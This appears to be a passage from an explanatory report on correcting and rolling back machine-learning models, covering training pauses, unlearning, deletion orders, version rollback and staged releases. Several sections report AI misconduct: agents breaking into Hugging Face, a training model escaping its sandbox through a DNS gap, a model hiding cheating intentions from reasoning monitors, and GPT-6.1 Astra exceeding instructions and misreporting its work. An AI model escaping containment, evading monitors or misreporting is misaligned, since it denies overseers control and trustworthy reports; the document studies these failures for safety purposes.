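Rewinding restores a model's earlier weights, but it can't undo anything the model did to the outside world during training. This became a practical problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and the training software strengthens behaviour that scores well. A training run of this kind can cause harm before anyone deploys the model.

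OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause followed an internal test in July in which, according to *The Law of Stop*, about 700 of its agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller ones.

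OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing runs. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their outputs.

Soon afterwards, on 20 September, a model in a training run was practising web searches on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach the real internet and a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, that an automatic shutdown failed, and that the run continued for another two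 and a half hours. If the flag was of the most serious kind, OpenAI's rule called for a pause about 45 minutes after the breach. Detection took only about a tenth of the time the run took to stop after the breach, so a faster alarm would have made little difference, unlike in the case of the lender's income fault.

Press reports differ on why OpenAI then paused its other work. OpenAI's own incident report gives the breach of 20 September as the reason, though the timing suggests a connection with its agents' activity on government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that the agents had gone beyond their instructions on those sites during the summer. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the incident report's explanation.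 OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, but the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

The company would not resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One flaw found in the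 exercise was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web servers use.

Outsiders had little opportunity to check whether OpenAI had met its conditions. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified the fixes. None of the forty AI governance instruments surveyed in *The Law of Stop* gives a complete account of when a stopped system may resume.

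A few days into the pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had already trained. It did so because tests had shown that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then describe its work inaccurately. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) treats this as a separate decision from the pause.

### Training again

Pausing and rewinding help only while a run is in progress or its checkpoints still exist. The lender's engineers, who traced a supplier's bad files to two finished models, need another way to remove the files' effects.

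The most thorough option is full retraining, in which engineers train a new model from random weights on the corrected dataset, using the original code and settings. The bad records can't shape the new weights directly, but they may still do so indirectly, for instance through a postcode average computed during the bad week or through settings that the engineers chose because they worked well on the old data.

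Repeating training takes the lender 40 minutes, plus evaluation and approval, which will probably take much longer. For a large language model, it is too expensive to be a routine correction, such as removing a document whenever someone asks. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for training the largest Llama 3.1 model, so one repetition would cost about $62 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

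Fine-tuning takes far less computation than repeating the training. The engineers continue training the existing model on correct examples until its answers improve. However, this does not remove what the model learned from the bad examples. The model may behave well on inputs that resemble the new data and badly elsewhere, and it may lose abilities that the new data doesn't exercise.

Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result as retraining the whole system without the bad data, but with less computation. Exact methods retrain part of the system, which guarantees that the bad data has no influence. Approximate methods adjust the finished weights to get close to that result, but may not succeed.

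### Sharded training

The best-known exact method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). Engineers split the training data at random into equal parts, or shards, and train a separate model on each. For each query, the system combines the outputs of all the models, for example by majority vote. To delete a record, the engineers remove it from its shard and retrain only that shard's model.

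Suppose K people ask for deletion and the engineers handle all the requests together. A given shard escapes one deletion with probability 1 − 1/S. If the records are spread independently, it escapes all K with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected share of the system that the engineers have to retrain is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

If they handle each request as it arrives, every deletion costs 1/S of a full training, and the total is K/S.

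| Deletions | 20 shards, handled together | 20 shards, one at a time | 200 shards, handled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% | 9.5% |
| 100 | over 99% | 500% | 39% |

With 20 shards, the saving is almost gone by the hundredth deletion. Handling requests in batches reduces the work, but the old model stays in service in the meantime, and a privacy law may set a deadline.

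More shards delay the problem, but each model learns from less data. With 200 shards, each model is trained on only 0.5% of the records. This does less harm on simple tasks than on hard ones. Bourtoule and colleagues unlearned records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For ImageNet, they also had to start from a model already trained on other images.

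Slicing reduces retraining further. Within each shard, the software adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new one. To delete a record, engineers rewind to the checkpoint from just before its slice and continue from there. If the software makes the same number of passes at each stage, this takes on average (2R + 1)/(3R) of the work of retraining the whole shard, where R is the number of slices. That fraction never falls below two-thirds, however many slices they use.

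SISA suits scattered deletions, such as when individual customers withdraw their own records. It helps little with the lender's faulty supplier, whose thousands of records would be in every shard. The lender could give each supplier its own shard, so that faulty data from one supplier affects only one model. But each model would then be trained on only one supplier's customers and might make poor predictions about everyone else's. The engineers would also have to choose the shards before they knew which data would be faulty.

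### Approximate unlearning

Developers of large language models mostly study approximate methods, since they can't easily train and run 20 separate models. One simple technique reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on the text that the model should forget. This alone can quickly ruin the model, so the software trains it on other text at the same time to keep the loss there low.

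Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the resulting model with one that never saw the data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *TOFU*, from 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, so that a model could know about them only from the test's training data. They trained one model on all 200 authors and a reference model on only those the first was meant to remember. After unlearning the rest, the first model should be statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

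A model can pass a question-and-answer test of forgetting and still hold the information, so later studies tried to recover it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did so by rounding the weights to four bits, a routine way to make models smaller. The study measured how much of the knowledge models retained after they were meant to forget it. With methods that also try to preserve general abilities, the average was 21% before rounding and 83% after. A likely reason is that these methods change the weights so little that many of them round to the same values as the original weights.

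Further training also recovers knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. This matters most when the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. Outsiders who can only send it questions can't use either of these routes, but they may still find a question that draws out the knowledge.

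Approximate unlearning has also failed to reliably remove the effects of poisoned training data, which an overseer might especially want it to do. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found this for a range of methods, even after giving them the exact poisoned examples to forget and a generous amount of computing power. Real overseers would be in a worse position because they would first have to find the examples.

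Stronger results come from methods closer to retraining. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied an ordinary unlearning method and then trained a partly randomised copy of the model to imitate the result. The copy learned the behaviour without most of the hidden knowledge. It resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on filtered data, but producing it took 60–80% as much computing power. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text about biological threats before training. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. This supports filtering data before training, although it doesn't help anyone whose model is already trained.

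### What can go wrong with a correction

Repeating a training run rarely produces the same model, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Even with the same random numbers, chips working in parallel may add values in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences grow over thousands of steps. Exact repeatability is possible, but achieving it for the language model PaLM took deliberate engineering.

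Two models trained the same way can also have the same average accuracy but behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models differing only in their random starting point scored about equally well on ordinary tests but diverged on tests of unusual conditions. If such differences changed 1% of the lender's decisions, 43,200 applications a day would have a different outcome, and no one could give the applicants a reason for it.

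This makes it hard to tell whether a correction worked. The lender could train several models on the old data and several on the corrected data, each with different random numbers. If the two groups clearly differ more from each other than the models within each group do, the corrected data is the likely cause. Training a large language model this many times is unaffordable, so engineers usually have to judge from a single run.

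Retraining can also bring in new faults. Between the first run and its repetition, someone may have updated a software library, rewritten the feature that computes the ratio of debt to income, or added a month of unchecked data. A careful engineer repeats the run with the recorded versions of everything and changes only what was wrong. This is harder when the recorded version has a security hole or no longer runs on current machines. (Retraining on records that the model's own decisions shaped is a separate danger.)

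Other corrections hide a fault without fixing it. Suppose the lender finds that its model refuses too many people from certain neighbourhoods and deletes the postcode from its inputs. The model may learn to infer the neighbourhood from the shop where the customer is buying, in which case the refusals will continue. An auditor who checks only whether the model uses postcodes will miss the problem.

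Penalising what a model writes can have a similar effect. Modern language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, and it learned to cheat without revealing the intention. An overseer who tracked only openly planned cheating would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had worked.

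The penalty applied only to intentions that the model revealed in its reasoning, so the model could avoid it equally well by hiding an intention or giving it up. If an overseer discovers that a run has penalised the model's reasoning in this way, rewinding to a checkpoint from before the penalty is safer than training the model to be open again, because more training on the reasoning would again reward what the model writes, whether or not it is true.

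### Orders to delete a model

Sometimes a regulator decides how a company must correct a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The reasoning is that a company shouldn't benefit from data it had no right to use, and if Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would still have had the models trained on them.

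The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, went further. The FTC alleged that face recognition in Rite Aid's shops had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years and told it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also had to instruct third parties to delete theirs.

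Deleting the whole model avoids the weaknesses of approximate unlearning, since no weights remain from which anyone could recover the data. But the company loses everything the model learned from legitimate data, along with any older versions it might have wanted to restore. Investigators also lose evidence, unless the regulator lets someone keep a sealed copy.

It is hard to confirm that a company has deleted a model as required. An inspector can see that a file is gone from the registry, but copies may remain among the month's checkpoints, in backups, on the servers that ran the model, or on an engineer's laptop. Searching for files with the same digital fingerprint finds only identical copies, and either rounding the weights or training for one more step changes the fingerprint. A second model trained to imitate the deleted one contains none of the original weights but may behave in much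 the same way.

A model's weights alone can't prove that a company did or didn't train on a particular record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different datasets can produce practically the same weights. An auditor would have to check the training process, which requires trustworthy lineage records from the time of the run. If the company didn't keep them, the regulator has to rely largely on the company's word. And if the company has published the weights, it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

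## Restoring an earlier version of a model

A retrained model takes time to build, evaluate and approve, and the faulty one keeps making decisions in the meantime. Rollback is quicker because the earlier version already exists and has worked in service. The lender can return from version 12 of its loan model to version 11 within minutes if it has kept everything version 11 needs. An organisation that doesn't store versions can't easily add rollback, so *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a proposal for automating such responses, recommends building versioning before automation.

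### From registry entry to restored service

In MLflow, an open-source model registry, each version of a model has a number and a link to the training run that produced it. Engineers can add tags, such as one showing that the version passed its checks. They can also give a version an alias, which is a name they can later move to another version. If the lender's software loads whichever version is called "champion", an engineer rolls back by moving that name from version 12 to version 11. Servers that have already loaded version 12 will keep using it until they look up the name again.

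Other registries tie the switch to an approval status. In SageMaker, a machine-learning service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a reviewer marks each version as approved or rejected. *Amazon SageMaker model registry now supports rollback of deployed models* (2021) announced that rejecting the deployed version would restore the previous approved one. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* specifies that, with AWS's project templates, the software deploys the latest version that is still approved.

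That version may have the same fault. Suppose versions 11 and 12 both learned from the faulty supplier's files, and only version 10 is clean. If the engineer rejects version 12 first, the software deploys version 11, so she should start by rejecting version 11. This redeploys version 12. She can then reject version 12, which brings back version 10. She also has to be careful when tidying old records, because changing a version from rejected to approved deploys it.

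The best version to restore is usually the latest one that worked well in service and whose lineage doesn't include the fault. Before switching, the engineer can run it on last week's applications to check that it still performs well on current customers. She then loads it alongside version 12 and moves the traffic over, often in steps, as in a canary release. Someone also has to decide whether to rescore applications that version 12 approved but the lender hasn't yet paid out. Engineers usually keep the restored version in place for a set period before they allow another release.

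A provider with many models may need several rollbacks for one fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a code change in August 2025 that triggered a compiler bug, which sometimes made Claude models discard the most probable next word. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' complaints about Opus 3 matched the bug. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug in that model.

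To confirm that the old behaviour has returned, the lender can save a few thousand applications with the scores version 11 gave them, and resubmit them after restoring it. The scores should match except for rounding. A language model's output is partly random, so engineers have to compare rates over many answers, such as how often it refuses a request. In either case the test must reach every server, and the faulty model must fail it, because otherwise a pass doesn't show that the fault has gone. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

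The failed version should stay in the registry, marked as rejected, with its settings, logs and a sample of its inputs and outputs. Engineers need this evidence to find the cause, and the lender needs it to find the affected applicants. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales-forecasting system, also includes tracing who was affected. Rolling back doesn't erase forecasts that other departments have already used, so the company has to issue a correction identifying the affected versions and the required follow-up. Privacy rules can limit the available evidence. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, which kept them from examining some of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

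### What has to go back together

A model's weights are only one part of the system that produces its outputs. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes a system's behaviour as a function B(c) of its whole configuration,

c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e)

where k is the code, d the data, f the feature definitions, θ the weights, p the prompts and e the software environment. Alenezi argues that engineers should roll back c as a unit. *Phorecaster365* likewise keeps the feature definitions and calibration with each earlier model, because the model file alone can't reproduce the earlier service.

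| Part to restore | What happens if the newer one stays |
|---|---|
| Weights | The faulty model keeps answering |
| Preprocessing | The old model gets inputs cleaned or scaled in a way it never learned |
| Feature definitions | An input keeps its name but has a different meaning |
| Prompts | Instructions written for the newer model steer the older one |
| Thresholds | The same score leads to a different decision |
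| Retrieval index | Searches return the wrong documents |

Suppose version 11 of the loan model uses a single feature, r, the applicant's debt as a percentage of annual income. It estimates the probability of default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.05r))

and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. For version 12, the engineers redefined r as a fraction, so that 60% became 0.6, and raised the cut-off to 20% because the new model's estimates ran higher. When version 12 fails, they roll back. The table shows what happens to two applicants, depending on how much the engineers restore.

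| What the engineers restore | Debt of 60% | Debt of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, feature definition and cut-off | 27%, refused | 12%, refused |
| Weights and feature definition | 27%, refused | 12%, approved |
| Weights only | 1.9%, approved | 1.8%, approved |

If the lender restores only the weights, version 11 treats 0.6 as a debt of 0.6% of income rather than 60%. It gives every applicant who owes less than a year's income a default probability under 2%, and the lender approves them all. The software reports no error, because 0.6 is a valid number. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) similarly warns that slight changes to preprocessing or thresholds can significantly alter how small devices behave in the field.

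Retrieval indexes cause a similar problem for language models that look up documents before answering. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers called a vector, and the search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) points out that a different embedding model gives every document a new vector, even if no document has changed. If engineers restore the old embedding model but keep the new index, the search compares a question vector from the old model with document vectors from the new one, and the two aren't comparable.

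Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, measured this mismatch in the other direction, with a new model searching an old index of a million texts. The search found 59–72% as many of the correct top-ten results as a search with a matching index. With two very different embedding models, the figure fell to 21%. A small learned translation between the two sets of vectors raised the usual figure to 95–99%, but the figure for the very different models only to 72%. Engineers could use such a translation while they rebuild a lost index. They would probably still have to rebuild it, since *When the Bill Falls* (2026) concludes that reusing an old index in a complete migration only postpones re-encoding every document. They can avoid the problem by keeping the earlier model's index and adding new documents to it.

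Sometimes the fault lies in the software around a model rather than in its weights. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced this to three software changes. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added a prompt instruction to keep answers short. They reversed or fixed these on 7, 10 and 20 April respectively. The weights were unaffected, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes, so restoring an older model would have left all three faults in place.

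### Knight Capital

A partial rollback can do more harm than the original fault. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a faulty software release, and its staff made the problem worse by removing the new code. Knight's trading software did not use machine learning, but engineers can make the same mistake with any versioned system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission after its investigation, describes what happened.

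Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The servers still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the technician's work, and no one noticed the mistake.

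When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer registered completed orders and so kept sending more. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked. New orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to four million trades, and Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

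Removing the newest code, a natural first response, was unsafe here because the older code had been broken for seven years and the flag had acquired a new meaning. A safe rollback would also have had to stop the flagged orders from reaching the servers. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff had also missed an early warning when an internal system sent 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases.

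### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had a sound earlier version to return to, but had difficulty recognising the fault.

OpenAI explained the update briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then much more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

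Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process did not test for it. OpenAI chose to launch the model based on the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

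The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The programmer Willison (2025) observes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the prompt change was a temporary fix. Engineers have to remember to remove such a fix when they restore the old weights, since instructions that restrain a flattering model might make its predecessor curt.

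About five days passed between the start of the faulty ChatGPT model's rollout and the end of its rollback, though the rollback itself took only one day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Restoring the old model changed the answers they got from then on, but it couldn't undo decisions people had already made because of the faulty model's encouraging answers.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and user tests overrule its expert testers. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. It promised to block launches over behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models in an optional early phase. OpenAI offered no evidence at the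 time that these measures would have caught the fault. In 2026 it acted in line with its promises by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests.

### When the old version no longer fits

An old version can become unusable while it is stored in the registry. If the lender has opened in Switzerland since it trained version 11, that version's training data included no Swiss incomes. If the checkout software has stopped sending a field that version 11 needs, the model may fail or, worse, treat the missing value as zero.

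Newer code may also contain protections that nobody knows about. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a fault in how Claude picks words. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. Rolling back to software from before such a workaround could have the same effect.

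Security is another reason not to return to an old version. Version 11 may depend on a software library with a flaw that attackers have since learned to exploit, and an older chatbot may be vulnerable to attacks that no longer work on its successor. Engineers can patch the library and keep the old weights, but that combination has never run in service and needs testing. If there's no time to test it, sending applications to staff may be safer.

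The old version may also be gone because of a storage limit, a regulator's order or a careless clean-up. Saving storage space is a poor reason to delete it, because at two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, far less than the terabyte needed for a full training checkpoint. Keeping such a model loaded on chips and ready to take over costs much more, so many organisations will have to accept a slower rollback.

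### Customers who don't control the version

Suppose the lender pays an outside provider for a language model that reads applicants' payslips. If the lender's software requests the model by a general name, the provider decides which version runs. According to Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases*, one version of each model in Google's registry always carries the default alias, and that version runs whenever a caller doesn't specify another. When the provider moves such an alias to a new version, the lender gets that version even if the lender isn't ready for it. The lender can roll back only if the provider also offers the old version under a fixed name.

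Version pinning, which means requesting an exact version of the model, lets the lender test a new version on its own payslips before switching to it. But pinning also keeps the lender on a faulty version after the provider has moved everyone else off it, and it works only until the provider retires the pinned version.

Pinning a model's version doesn't necessarily keep everything around the weights the same. In August 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Customers couldn't avoid this by specifying the version, because they were already getting the model they had asked for.

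### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot roll back the copies that other people download. It can take down the file, publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. These steps protect people who haven't downloaded the model yet and those who choose to update. Everyone else can keep running the faulty version on their own machines, where the developer has no alias to move or endpoint to disable. For these copies, the time to take effect in the exposure formula has no upper limit.

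The fault can also spread to other models. People fine-tune or compress published weights and share the results under new names, and correcting the original does not correct these derived models. Someone who wants the harmful behaviour can also keep the old file. A developer can reduce the risk by offering the model only through its own endpoint for some months before publishing the weights. If a serious fault appears during that time, the developer can still restore the earlier version for every user.

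### Users who don't know that the model changed

OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so users had to work out why ChatGPT was behaving differently. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) analyses this problem. Update opacity occurs when expert users can't tell why a model now gives a different output for the same input. This can happen because nobody kept the records, users can't get them in time, or the explanation is too technical to help.

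People learn when to trust a system by using it, and an update can make that experience misleading even if it improves the model on average. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a system that advises doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. The provider retrains it after a scanner upgrade, and overall accuracy rises slightly, but the advice for some elderly patients changes. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the change keeps a patient under observation when they should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system met its legal requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the update.

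Announcing every update would bury the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider measures the system in several respects at deployment (t₀) and after each update (tᵢ), and tells users about the update if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where m is the list of measurements, Δ is a measure of the difference between two such lists, and ε is the threshold. Doctors would see a short notice in the program they already use, with details one tap away, while auditors would get a full log. Ferrario and Hatherley haven't tested whether such notices improve decisions.

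Whether a provider notifies users of an update depends on which metrics it tracks. Suppose a lender adds up the absolute changes in its metrics, in percentage points, and sets the notification threshold ε at 5. An update raises accuracy from 91% to 92% and the refusal rate from 20% to 21%. The total is 2, so the lender doesn't notify its loan officers. If it also tracks the refusal rate for applicants under 25, which rose from 30% to 36%, the total is 8 and it notifies them.

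The rule can also miss a rollback. Suppose the lender first deployed version 11, used version 12 for six months and then returned to version 11. The measurements return to roughly their values at t₀, so Δ is close to zero and the rule requires no notice, even though the officers have spent six months getting used to version 12. The lender can catch this change by also comparing each version with the one it replaces, which Ferrario and Hatherley's measure allows.

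## Limiting, diverting and disabling a deployed model

The lender can roll back a model only if it has a sound earlier version. If it has none, or doesn't yet know which version is at fault, it can still reduce the number of decisions the model makes. The table lists the controls for this, roughly from the mildest to the most drastic for users. The times are typical and depend on how an organisation has built its systems.

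| Control | Control point | What users see | How fast it acts | How staff reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse release | Approval status in the registry | The current version, as before | Before any user meets the new model | Approve the version |
| Shadow running | Router that copies requests | No change | Before any user meets the new model | Stop copying requests |
| Canary release | Traffic split in the router | A small share get the new version | Seconds to minutes | Set the share to zero |
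| Feature flag | Setting that the running software reads | One function changes or disappears | Seconds to minutes | Switch the flag back |
| Rate limit | Gateway in front of the model | Delays or a request to try later | Seconds | Raise the limit |
| Divert to a fallback | Routing rule | A cruder or slower decision | Seconds, if the fallback is already running | Route requests back in steps |
| Revoke credentials | List of valid keys | An error, for the chosen callers only | Seconds to an hour | Issue new keys for callers to install |
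| Disable the endpoint | The endpoint's on-off setting | A fallback or an error, for everyone | Seconds to minutes | Re-enable it, reloading the model if necessary |

### Refusing release

A release gate is a set of conditions that a candidate model must meet before the registry marks it as approved. The lender might require that a new loan model predict defaults at least as well as the old one on last year's loans, and that no age group's refusal rate rise by more than two percentage points. Staff should set these thresholds before they see the results, because relaxing a threshold is tempting once a finished model has narrowly missed it.

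OpenAI made such a refusal in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of two regressions. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

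Each fault makes the other worse, since a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model doesn't report. The model had also improved by becoming more persistent in completing tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. A gate that tested only task completion might have approved GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

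People outside OpenAI can't tell how strict the gate was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported it, but said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or dropped it.

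Seven weeks later OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the report's main findings. Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar fault. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, readers can't tell whether OpenAI had improved on the cancelled model or accepted a similar fault.

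A gate's reliability also depends on its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that behaves better under evaluation could pass a gate it should fail. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. A developer that retrains a rejected model should therefore judge it partly on tests not used in the retraining.

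Refusing to release a model doesn't prevent harm from its developer's own use of it. OpenAI used the GPT-6.2 models internally as well as releasing them, and its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A developer needs a separate approval step for internal use, with its own limits on tools and network access.

### Shadow and canary releases

Shadow running tests a new version on real requests without acting on its output. The lender's router sends each application to both versions. The applicant gets the old version's decision, and the new version's score goes into a log. Since both score the same people, engineers can list every applicant whose decision would change and examine a sample of them. The lender pays for the extra computing, but the new version's mistakes don't affect any applicant during the test.

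The shadow copy must not have side effects. If each version fetches its own credit report, the bureau may record two enquiries for one applicant. If the lender shadowed an agent that sends e-mails, customers would receive every message twice. Engineers replace such actions with simulated ones, which leaves part of the new system untested. Shadow running also can't show how customers would react to the new version's decisions, or whether applicants approved only by the new version would repay their loans.

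In a canary release, the router should randomly assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version, so that a customer who tries again doesn't get a different answer. If the new version does badly, the engineer sets its share of traffic to zero, and the old version, which is still running, handles all requests.

A phased release to chosen customers can give potential victims time to prepare. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to businesses only, to let them address vulnerabilities first. Such a release provides weaker evidence than a random canary about what will happen when everyone has the model, because businesses use it differently from the public.

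### How large a canary has to be

Suppose 1% of the old version's requests fail with a software error, and the lender wants to know whether the new version's rate has risen to 1.5%. Chance alone will make the two measured rates differ a little. Engineers usually choose a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally good, and that detects a real rise of this size 80% of the time, a figure statisticians call the test's power. Each group then needs

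n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

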